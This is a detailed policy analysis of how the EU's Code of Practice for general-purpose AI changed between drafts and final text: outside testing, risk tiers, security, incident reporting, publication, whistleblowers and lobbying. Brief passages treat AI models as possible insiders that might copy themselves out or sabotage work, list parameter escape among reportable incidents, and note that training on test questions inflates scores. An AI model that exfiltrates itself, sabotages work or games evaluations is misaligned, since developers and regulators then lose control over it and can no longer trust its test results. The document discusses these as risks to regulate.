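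The same Measure is weaker than the third draft in some ways. It exempts similarly safe or safer models, whereas the third draft's Commitment mentioned such an exception only for assessments before release. It also lets companies store and analyse the evaluators' results to assess and reduce risk. Under the third draft, they needed express permission to store and analyse what testers typed and what the model answered. They still need permission to train on this material, which matters because a model trained on the test questions would score better without being any safer.

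Measure 3.5 also bars companies from "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their tests or for publishing the findings. A tester who probes a model for help with hacking looks a lot like a hacker, and without this protection a company could close the tester's account or threaten to sue. To qualify, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

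| Rule on outside testing | Third draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 November 2025 | No separate date; the Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 | Stronger |
| Outsiders' task before release | Risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations | Weaker |
| Example of an adequate search | Public call of at least two weeks | Public call of 20 business days | Stronger |
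| Excuse for having no evaluator | Failure to identify one | Failure to appoint one | Weaker |
| Exemption for similar models | For the whole model | Separately for each risk | Weaker |
| New modalities or affordances | Rule out the exemption | Matter only if they could foreseeably increase the risk materially | Weaker |
| Older models usable without a Code assessment | On the market before 2 May 2025 | On the market before 10 July 2025 | Weaker |
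| Access before release | Lowest sufficient level | Adequate access | Slightly stronger |
| Time for tests | 20 business days as an example | 20 business days as an example | Unchanged |
| Free access after release | Yes, including versions without certain safeguards | Yes, with chains of thought added | Stronger |
| Use of testers' data after release | Only with their permission | Allowed for managing risk, but not for training | Weaker |

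### A flagship and its smaller sibling

Suppose a company is about to release a flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor on general benchmarks. It also plans to release a smaller, cheaper model, which it trained on the flagship's answers and then on computer code. Assume that both count as models with systemic risk.

The flagship cannot count as "similarly safe or safer" for any risk. Even if it does no better than its predecessor on questions about pathogens, its general scores are more than slightly higher, and the comparison requires both kinds of score to be no higher. The company must therefore run its own tests on the flagship and have outsiders test it for each systemic risk. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing would take about eight weeks. The company can shorten the delay by running the call while the model is still in training.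 After the release, it must give outside evaluators free access.

The sibling can use the flagship as its reference once the company has finished assessing the flagship and the AI Office has the Model Report. The sibling scores lower than the flagship on general benchmarks and on biology, and the company sees no new way it could help someone build a weapon, so it needs no outside tests for that risk. But the extra training has made it better than the flagship at hacking tasks, so it is not similarly safe for cyber offence and outsiders must test it for that. The company still has to assess the sibling's other risks internally, though it need not repeat work that remains valid.

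Under the third draft, the sibling would have lost the exemption entirely because of its better hacking scores, and outsiders would have had to assess it for biological risks as well. The final text saves some work that would probably have found little. It also means that nobody outside the company checks, before release, whether the extra training weakened the sibling's refusals on biology. The sibling loses the exemption if the company knows that they became weaker and that this could materially increase the risk, but keeps it if the company hasn't noticed the change.

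### Who decides how much risk is too much?

After the tests, the company compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, these criteria must include risk tiers that the company defines in its Framework. No version of the Code set common tiers. The second draft came closest by requiring companies to define theirs on a "fixed and comparable scale". The third draft removed this requirement on the grounds that it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways. As a result, one company's "high" may be another's "moderate", and neither the AI Office nor the public can easily rank companies by how much risk they accept.

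The third draft required at least one tier at which the company considered the risk unacceptable, particularly without suitable safeguards. Its example was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. The final text instead requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This is weaker because a company no longer has to specify in advance what risk it would consider unacceptable. If a model reaches the top tier, the company can add a higher one and explain why the risk is still acceptable. The difference is limited, though, because the third draft also let companies rely on safeguards to make a dangerous model acceptable.

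The final text is stronger on how companies define the tiers. The third draft let them use harmful outcomes alone, so a tier could have been a certain amount of damage from cyberattacks. Unless a company could predict that damage, it would learn that its model had reached the tier only after the damage occurred. Companies must now base tiers on what the model can do, which they can test before release.

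Companies must also leave a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins where a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 45%. If more skilled testers with better tools could raise this to 55%, the company should treat the model as being in the higher tier. The final text requires a margin that allows for tests that understate what a model can do, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. The third draft listed much the same factors but called for companies to express the margin in numbers where possible, while the final text only requires it to be "appropriate".

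The rule on whether to release a model changed the most. Under the third draft, companies committed to comparing the model's risk with their criteria and using the result "to inform the decision". If the risk was unacceptable, they had to take "appropriate steps", such as adding safeguards or not releasing the model. For a model already on sale, they could restrict or withdraw it or "otherwise address" the risk. Measure 4.2 of the final text is firmer: companies "will only proceed" if the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company cannot keep an unacceptably dangerous model for its own staff. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before it goes on.

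| Rule on acceptable risk | Third draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line for the four mandatory risks | At least one unacceptable tier | At least one tier that the model has not reached | Weaker |
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, tendencies, outcomes or other measures | Capabilities, with other measures optional | Stronger |
| Safety margin | In numbers where possible | Appropriate to the risk | Slightly weaker |
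| Plan for stopping | Framework sets out when and how the company will stop | No separate plan required | Weaker |
| Decision to proceed | Comparison with the criteria informs it | Only if the risks are acceptable | Stronger |
| Risk that is acceptable but not negligible | Company considers reducing it further | No such step | Weaker |
| Release in stages | Best efforts, as necessary | One example of a possible safeguard | Weaker |

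The firmer rule still depends on what the company itself considers acceptable. A developer with lenient criteria can fully comply with Measure 4.2 and release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back. The Code also does not rule out marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because competitors' models already pose comparable risks. A release does not need the AI Office's approval. The company has to justify its criteria in the Framework and its decision in the Model Report, and the Office can challenge a poor justification, but normally only after the company has made its decision.

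Even so, under the new wording, a company plainly breaks the Code if it goes ahead after its own assessment finds an unacceptable risk. It could have argued under the third draft that it had weighed the finding and taken steps it thought appropriate.

The third draft required companies to write down in advance the conditions under which they would not proceed, and the steps for withdrawing a model and falling back on another. The loss of this plan is a drawback. Businesses may depend on a model by the time it has to be withdrawn, and a company that has already worked out how to move them to an older one will find it easier to withdraw it.

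### What happened to the performance indicators?

The drafters originally planned to check companies' judgement with key performance indicators (KPIs), which would show whether a company had fulfilled each Measure. In its survey on the first draft, the European Commission asked participants which KPI they would add for each Measure. In the second draft, the drafters still expected the final text to have more detailed KPIs than their first examples. They also described a possible "if-then" structure, in which a company whose model had a certain capability would put certain safeguards in place, and KPIs would track them.

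The third draft removed all the KPIs, and the European Commission told participants not to expect any in the final text. The drafters usually explained that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without achieving its purpose. They gave this reason for six Measures on risk analysis, including those on rigorous evaluations and on monitoring after release. For the Measure on drawing out a model's full abilities, the indicator had been "engineering hours spent". The drafters thought this did not suit the size and structure of many developers and would have been insufficient anyway. Some participants had also misread the KPIs on company governance as compulsory.

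The drafters removed all the indicators, although the risk that companies would game them is an argument only against bad ones. Hours spent on testing are a bad indicator, because a careless team can spend a thousand hours on a test and learn nothing. The drafters said that they had "sharpened" the reporting duties instead. The AI Office can read a company's explanation of its work, but it has fewer fixed measures to check that explanation against.

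The final text drops two of the third draft's other yardsticks. Under that draft, companies were to bring the evaluations they reported up to the standard of a major machine-learning conference or a leading scientific journal. They were also to use their best efforts to define numerical warning signs that a model was approaching a tier, at least for the four mandatory risks. The final text still includes some numbers, such as the 20 business days for tests and the minimum of five random samples of inputs and outputs that the Model Report must include from each relevant evaluation.

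The final text replaces the indicators with general standards, most importantly that evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. This standard is demanding and, unlike a fixed number, rises as testing methods improve. But losing the indicators made the Code harder to enforce. If a company reports a weak evaluation, the AI Office has to establish what the state of the art was at the time and show that the company fell short of it, whereas with a good indicator it could have pointed to a missed target.

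## How did the rules on security, reporting and publication change?

Besides testing, the safety chapter covers how a company protects its model from theft, what it tells the AI Office and the public, and how it treats staff who raise concerns. The final text removed the duty to prepare for attacks by states and the firm ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, but it made several reporting duties stricter. The third draft had already greatly weakened the rule on publication.

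### From RAND's security levels to a self-defined goal

Someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot filter their requests or close their account. All four texts therefore treated security as a way to reduce systemic risk.

In the first draft, a single Measure covered safety and security together. Participants asked for something more concrete, so the European Commission's second draft gave security its own Commitment and a required target, level SL3 on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes protection against a stronger class of attacker. SL3 covers insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal gangs, while SL4 and SL5 cover attacks by states. The draft also "encouraged" companies to aim for SL4 or above if they expected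 state-level attackers.

The third draft kept SL3 as the minimum, but it required companies, rather than encouraging them, to "advance research on and implement" protections at SL4 or higher if they could reasonably foresee attacks of the kind SL4 is meant to stop.

The final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets no RAND level. Each company defines a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to keep out. This sounds as if a company could choose any goal it liked, but the goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as attackers who:

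- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation;
- already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

This closely follows RAND's description of the outside attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, so the minimum is about as demanding as before, at least in the attackers it covers.

The final text is weaker than the third draft on the most capable attackers, such as state hackers. A Security Goal must also include "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects state hackers has to plan for them. But the third draft's test was what a company could reasonably foresee, which is harder to evade than a test of what it expects. The final text also sets no level of protection against states and no longer requires research towards one. It now cites RAND's report only as an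 example of guidance with which a company can compare its security in the Model Report.

If a foreign intelligence service spent two years and €20 million trying to copy a frontier model, the attack would far exceed the minimum in the glossary. The third draft would have required at least SL4 from a developer that could reasonably foresee the attempt. The final text requires a developer that expects such an attack to include the intelligence service in its Security Goal, but lets the developer decide which protections are enough. The minimum does apply if the service places an agent among the company's staff, because the definition of insider threats includes industrial spies who have infiltrated the company.

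There was a reasonable case for dropping SL4. The duty was to do research towards SL4, which suggests that companies did not yet know how to reach it, and the AI Office would have struggled to enforce such a duty. But the drafters noted in the third draft that some security measures can take up to a year to put in place, so a company that waits until it expects a state to attack may start too late.

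The final text also protects fewer assets. The earlier drafts covered "associated assets", including unreleased algorithmic insights, and the third draft added training data and training code to the definition. The detailed rules in the final text concentrate on the model's parameters. A thief who copies a new training method does not get a finished model, but could use the method to build one.

The final text is stricter than the third draft about which security measures companies must take. The second draft listed measures that companies had to include. After complaints that this was too prescriptive, the third draft made them "illustrative examples" of how to reach SL3. Under Appendix 4 of the final text, a company must implement every listed measure or an alternative that achieves the same objective, and justify any alternative in its Model Report. The list includes multi-factor authentication,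 a register of every device that stores parameters, and at least 256-bit encryption. It also adds checks for tampering with training data and periodic tests of staff integrity.

The third draft also began to count AI models as possible insiders, in case a model tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its work. The final text keeps this and requires isolated test environments or an equivalent. The third draft included such environments only as an example.

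Some security requirements became looser between drafts. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, while the final text requires outside reviews only if the company lacks the expertise itself. The second draft applied its protections to every copy of an unreleased model, starting before training began. The third draft let companies prioritize riskier versions, and the final text lets them phase in security as a model becomes more capable. The final text also exempts any model weaker than one already available to download.

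### What the AI Office sees before a release

The first draft already based its safety rules on a Framework and continuous risk assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The second draft added a timetable for checking the Framework. Companies had to assess at least every six months whether it was still adequate, and check six months after each release whether they had followed it.

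Many participants, particularly developers, complained that this would create paperwork without making models much safer. The European Commission's third draft therefore required a review of the Framework only every 12 months or after a material change, and dropped the separate check on whether the company had followed it. The final text keeps the 12-month interval but restores the check. A company must record and explain each departure from its Framework and, if there is a risk of further departures, plan how to prevent them.

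The final text keeps the third draft's rule that a company must send the AI Office its full Framework within five business days of approving it. It adds a deadline for that approval, which must come within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria, and at least two weeks before release.

However, the AI Office lost a useful early report. Under the third draft, a company had four weeks from the notification to send the Office an assessment of the particular model, even if training had not finished. It would have included:

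- the capabilities that the company expected the model to have;
- the tests and safeguards it was planning;
- any results it already had;
- the risks that could arise during development.

One example of a development risk was AI making the company's researchers five times more productive. If the development risks were significant, the company also had to update the assessment at later milestones when something material had changed, unless it had completed one in the previous 12 weeks.

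The final text has no equivalent. Companies must still assess their models during development and estimate in the Framework when they will reach the next risk tier. But the Office will usually have to wait for the Model Report to see a detailed assessment of a specific model. This weakens the rules, because a regulator that learns about a problem during training can raise it before the company has announced a launch date and customers have made plans.

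### The Model Report and its 15-day delay

Under the third draft, companies had to give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report by the time they released a model. The final text keeps this deadline but allows companies to deliver the report up to 15 business days late and to remove information if national security laws require it.

The company can use the delay only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also promptly provide an interim report. The report explains why the company thinks the risks are acceptable, what would change its mind, how it made the decision, and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape, for example through a much more efficient training technique. It need not include the full test results, outside evaluators' reports or the description of the company's security.

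The Office might therefore have to wait until three weeks after a model's release for the evidence behind the company's conclusions, when millions of people could already be using the model. The practical loss is limited because the Office does not approve releases, and under the third draft it could have received the report on launch day. But the delay gives companies three more weeks in which the Office cannot check their claims against the results.

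The rules on updating the report became stricter. Some participants had read the second draft as requiring an update at least every six months. The third draft made clear that companies needed to update the report only when a material change undermined their reasons for accepting the risk. The final text keeps that trigger and adds a six-monthly update for a company's most capable models. Companies don't need the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

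If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new risk assessment and an updated report, for example by giving it new tools, it must now finish both before the change reaches the market. The third draft set no such order, so it would have allowed a company to release a modest model, upgrade it a month later and assess the upgrade afterwards.

The final text also requires more information about the model's future. The Model Report must describe, in general terms, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. Companies must keep their detailed technical documentation for at least ten years after release. The third draft set this period at 12 months after the model's retirement, so documentation for a model retired after two years would have been kept for three years in total.

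### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific number of days. Participants thought the second draft left the timing too unclear, and many suggested deadlines that varied with the type of incident. For the third draft, the drafters adapted the deadlines that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for sorting job applications.

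| Deadline for the first report | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Same |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity incident involving the model, or theft or escape of its parameters | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of parameters |
| 10 days | Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | A person's death |
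| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Same, with mental health named |

The deadlines kept the same number of days, but the final text changed what triggers them. A severe injury that is not fatal probably moves from the 10-day deadline to the 15-day one. The third draft also required companies to report "immediately", with the number of days as the limit, while the final text gives only the limit. But companies now have to report if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model led to any of these harms. In the third draft, suspicion was enough for harm to people, rights, property or the environment, but the wording for infrastructure and cybersecurity did not mention suspicion.

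Suppose hackers use a model to cause lasting damage to a regional power grid on 1 March, and the developer discovers its model's involvement on 10 March. The developer must submit a first report by 12 March. The report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, what the developer is doing in response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. While the incident is unresolved, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

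The deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that investigates slowly has more time to report. The final text partly reduces this problem by requiring companies to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The third draft had offered such a search as one example of a suitable method.

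Companies must also keep their incident records for longer. The second draft set the period at 12 months, and the third raised it to 36 after participants said 12 was too short. The final text requires five years. This is one of the few provisions that became stronger in each of the last two rounds.

### Publication only where necessary

The AI Office treats what companies send it as confidential, so customers, researchers and the public depend on what companies publish. The second draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, or equivalent documents, with redactions. The drafters later noted that publishing such documents "already is a common practice in the industry".

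Even so, the drafters made the duty to publish conditional in the third draft. Companies would have to publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The drafters said this aligned the Code better with the AI Act. They had a point, since Article 55 of the Act contains no general duty to tell the public about risks.

Measure 10.2 of the final text keeps the condition in slightly different words. Companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Under this wording, a company can ask whether it needs to publish anything and, if so, how much.

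A company could argue that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full documents. The strength of this argument depends on the information. If a model's safeguards against writing malware fail in certain languages, businesses that build on the model may need to know so that they can add their own filters. Publishing that finding would plausibly be necessary to reduce the risk. Publishing the company's definitions of its risk tiers is harder to justify on those grounds, although outsiders would need them to judge whether the company was being careful.

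The final text made smaller cuts as well:

- Companies may now summarise their Frameworks. Under the third draft, a company that had to publish could satisfy the duty with a summary of the Model Report, but the Framework itself had to be the full document, apart from redactions.
- Summaries of Model Reports no longer have to give the reasons for releasing the model.
- Companies may remove sensitive commercial information without weighing the harm of disclosure against the benefit to society, as the third draft required.
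- A company need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

The condition may change little for companies that already publish these documents and want to continue. It will affect companies that have embarrassing results or decide that their reports reveal too much to competitors. The second draft would have required those companies to publish anyway. Now the AI Office would have to show that publication was necessary, which would be difficult for many documents.

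### From a whistleblower Commitment to an example of good culture

The second draft had a separate Commitment on protecting whistleblowers, which restated duties from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. Under the directive, employers must set up confidential reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months and protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

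Some participants worried that a paraphrase of the directive might diverge from the original and create legal confusion. Others pointed out that the directive did not apply to developers with fewer than 50 employees. The third draft moved the summary of the directive to a possible recital and replaced the old Commitment with what the drafters called a "modest" requirement. In the European Commission's text, companies committed to "not retaliating against any worker" who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. They also had to tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed.

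The final text has no Commitment on whistleblowers. Measure 8.3 requires companies to "promote a healthy risk culture" and lists seven example indicators of one. Two of these are that the company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and that it does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks. The list uses "and/or", so a company does not have to meet every indicator.

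The new wording is broader than the old in one respect. It covers "any person" who learned of the risk through work for the company, which should include contractors, and it names several forms of retaliation, from dismissal and legal action to bad performance reviews. But it protects workers less, because it gives non-retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture, while the third draft promised it outright. An employee dismissed for contacting the AI Office could have pointed to a direct breach of the third draft. Under the final text, the Office would have to argue that the dismissal showed an unhealthy risk culture. That argument might well succeed, but the company could answer that it met the other indicators of a healthy one.

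The directive and national laws still apply, as stated in the recitals of the final text, so most workers in the EU keep their protection. The change matters most for people those laws may not cover, such as staff of very small developers and perhaps employees outside the EU.

In their closing statement, the chairs named whistleblower protection as one of the remaining legal gaps. They recommended a dedicated AI Office channel with anonymous communication, response deadlines and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. Such a channel would help people report a risk, but it would not restore the company's promise not to retaliate against them.

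### Shorter text and lighter duties

Lawyers at Covington wrote on the firm's technology blog, Inside Global Tech (2025), that the safety chapter had been "shortened and simplified significantly". As examples, the lawyers cited the removal of the commitment on SL4 and one on sharing best practices.

Much of the shortening did not reduce what companies must do. The third draft contained long notes explaining its changes, and a final text does not need such notes. The number of safety Commitments fell largely because the drafters moved text. The duties to assess risk throughout a model's life and to review the Framework are now under the Commitment on Frameworks. The deadlines for notifying the AI Office now appear with the documents they concern, and documentation and publication share a Commitment. Only the third draft's Commitment against retaliation became a mere example.

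One deletion made the Code stricter. Under the third draft, the AI Office would presume that a company had properly assigned responsibility for systemic risk if it followed any one of several general standards, such as the risk-management standard ISO 31000. The final text removes that option, so a company must meet the Code's own detailed conditions to benefit from the presumption. These include having an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or product development.

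Removing the duty to share best practices reduced what the code asks of companies. Measure II.4.10 of the third draft required all but small and medium-sized companies to share tools and methods for evaluating models and reducing risk, where this was necessary to deal with systemic risk. The recipients could include smaller developers, outside assessors and universities. Companies did not have to share test data, which could have helped someone train a dangerous model or cheat on the tests.

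The drafters justified the duty by noting that models interact, so a malfunction in one could cause failures in others. This connected the duty rather weakly to Article 55, which makes each developer responsible for the risks of its own models. The final text only recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods in a recital.

The deletion also makes the requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations harder to apply. If the leading companies do not publish their best methods, smaller developers cannot copy them. The AI Office may see some of those methods in Model Reports, but it has to respect their confidentiality when it tells another company that its tests do not meet the requirement.

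| Rule | Second draft to third draft | Third draft to final text |
|---|---|---|
| Required security level | Stronger: SL4 became compulsory if a company could foresee state-level attacks | Weaker: similar minimum, but no set level against states |
| Listed security measures | Weaker: became examples | Stronger: required unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
| What companies must protect | Little change | Weaker: detailed rules concentrate on parameters |
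| Review of the Framework | Weaker: every 12 months instead of every six | Stronger: must again check whether the company followed it |
| Early assessment of a new model | Stronger: had to cover the particular model in detail | Weaker: removed |
| Model Report at release | No major change | Weaker: up to 15 business days late, with an interim report |
| Model Report updates | Clarified: needed only after a material change | Stronger: also every six months for the most capable models |
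| Incident deadlines | Stronger: 2, 5, 10 and 15 days | Mixed: suspicion counts for every type of harm, but some injuries get a later deadline |
| Incident records | Stronger: 36 months instead of 12 | Stronger: five years |
| Publication | Weaker: only where necessary | Weaker: less detail, and easier to withhold commercial information |
| Whistleblowers | Mixed: shorter promise, but it covered small companies | Weaker: became examples of a healthy risk culture |
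| Sharing best practices | Clarified: no duty to share test data | Weaker: removed |

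## Who pressed for changes, and did the text follow the pressure?

Companies, the US government, campaign groups and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) tried to change the Code between drafts. The companies got much of what they wanted on reporting and publication but failed to make outside testing optional. It is hard to say how far their lobbying caused the changes, because the drafters also had legal and practical reasons for many of them.

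### What the companies wanted

Google and Microsoft left the clearest record of lobbying. Their German subsidiaries sent papers on the Code to politicians in Berlin and disclosed them in Germany's lobbying register. Microsoft's disclosure is *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2025), and Google's is *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2025). National governments were worth lobbying because each has a seat on the AI Board, which had to judge whether the Code was adequate.

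On 10 February 2025, Microsoft wrote to the German economy ministry about the second draft. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, it asked for security rules that varied with the risk and for an end to six-monthly reports on each company's Framework. It also objected to giving outside evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models. Microsoft preferred looser arrangements such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

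A week later, Google sent the finance ministry its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Google argued that compulsory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks, that the public reporting went too far, and that the key performance indicators set perverse incentives. On the same day, it sent members of the German parliament a one-page version, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which emphasised European competitiveness more.

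Meta objected most strongly. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part.

The changes that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral wanted are less clear. Corporate Europe Observatory lists both among the companies invited to private workshops with the chairs, but attributes no particular demand to either. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in an interview that Europe's key problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation. His tone differed from Meta's, but the remark does not show what Mistral asked the chairs to change.

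The third draft, published in March, did not satisfy the industry. CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, told Euronews (2025) that "serious issues remain", including "burdensome external risk assessments". Another lobby group, DOT Europe, found the draft somewhat improved but thought parts still went beyond the Act. Twelve European digital associations called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

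Microsoft wrote to the economy ministry again on 8 April. Its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* is unusually precise and gives the number of the Measure to amend for most requests. Microsoft wanted to make outside assessment voluntary, take manipulation off the list of mandatory risks, and delete the early assessment of each new model. It also asked the drafters to merge overlapping Commitments and stop requiring companies to track near misses.

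### Washington's letter and Europe's request for a pause

In April 2025, after the third draft, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the Code as it then stood (Bertuzzi and Whitford, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, 2025). The Commission confirmed to Bloomberg that it had received the letter (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook*, 2025).

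MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* describes a démarche, a formal diplomatic representation, in which the US government asked the Commission to pause implementing the AI Act or at least fix the Code's flaws. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, noted that the letter repeated many complaints from US technology companies. The US Mission also asked for a Code that would "better enable AI innovation", appealing to the Commission's own new priority.

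By July, several European industries were also asking for a pause in the Act. Unlike a softer Code, a pause would have postponed the binding duties for both signatories and non-signatories. The Commission ruled out any attempt to "stop the clock", according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025).

### Pressure for a stricter Code

Civil society groups, by contrast, had been pushing for stricter rules since the first draft. CAIDP complained that the phrase "are encouraged" appeared 30 times in the second draft and asked for firm requirements instead. It also wanted companies to publish their risk assessments, and it asked for rules on independent evaluation and explicit recognition of large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk.

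The strongest reaction followed the third draft. In late March, MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to protest that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe, *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Agence Europe counted seven signatories to the letter, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former MEPs. *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (ANSA, 2025) reports that they called the change "dangerous" and "undemocratic" because it reinterpreted and narrowed a law that legislators had already agreed.

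These MEPs are well placed to say what Parliament wanted, but Parliament had to compromise with the member states, and a court would interpret the agreed text. The MEPs were also only partly right about the third draft, which still made some of these assessments compulsory.

Civil society groups argued in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that if companies chose which additional risks to assess, outside assessors would examine only those risks. They also warned that companies could refuse to tell firms that build on their models about the other risks. The final text partly addresses this problem by prescribing how companies must search for risks, but outside assessors still test only for the risks that the company identifies.

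Researchers differed more in the subjects they raised than in the side they took. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the influence of US companies could turn the Code into a meaningless document that legitimised existing practice. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, questioned why the safety section needed 61 pages. Researchers also shaped the text directly, since the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs included scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

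### Who could reach the drafters?

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. CCIA made the same complaint, putting the developers' share at 5%. But the developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 of the companies invited to those workshops, nearly half, were from the US.

About 350 other organisations had a more limited role. They submitted questions through an online tool before each meeting, and other participants voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's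 sources said that participants never received them.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends free expression, said officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible. By then the drafters had already taken discrimination off the mandatory list and made publication conditional, so the workshop came too late for two of the issues civil society cared about most.

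There is a reasonable case for giving developers some special access, but it doesn't explain why the minutes had to stay private. Developers know what their own tests can measure and which duties would be impractical, and they would have to follow the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. The consumer organisation BEUC even praised the chairs' openness and constructive approach in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

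The Commission's choice of contractors caused another dispute. It had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to help French companies adopt the Copilot assistant. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large developers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies.

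Insiders said that the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A slanted summary could matter when a handful of drafters have to digest hundreds of submissions, but the campaigners did not present an example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest.

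Access in the last few weeks matters more. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) claimed on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired that year, so the claim is worth taking seriously, but the two do not explain how they knew. Lawmakers also reportedly complained that most providers had seen the full final draft while nobody had consulted Parliament.

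If these accounts are right, companies could object to particular sentences in the last round while everyone else was still commenting on a draft from March. Companies did have a fair reason to read the Code before signing it, and Parliament had no formal vote on it.

### The argument that the Code exceeds the Act

The companies' main argument was legal. Google, Microsoft, Meta and the US government all claimed that the drafts went beyond the AI Act's requirements, which Google called "scope creep".

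A code is meant to fill in the Act's vague duties, so any useful code will contain elements that the Act does not. The US Mission wrote that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", but on its own this does not show that the code went too far. The companies needed to show that a particular duty conflicted with the Act or had no connection with it.

Google and CCIA claimed that the drafts revived ideas that legislators had rejected. If true, that would be a serious objection, since the chairs had no mandate to reopen the negotiations. However, neither Google's summary nor CCIA's statement to Haeck identified the rejected proposals, so readers cannot check whether the Code's provisions match them.

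Microsoft argued that the Code should encourage outside testing rather than require it. It pointed out that the Act requires evaluations without specifying who carries them out, and that Recital 114 allows internal or external testing "as appropriate". Microsoft also said that there were few expert assessors and no established standards for judging them.

The premises are mostly right, but the conclusion does not follow, because the words "as appropriate" leave open who decides what is appropriate. A code could reasonably treat outside testing as appropriate for a new frontier model and unnecessary for a minor update, and the third draft and the final text do roughly that. A company that disagrees can decline to sign and instead defend its internal tests to the AI Office.

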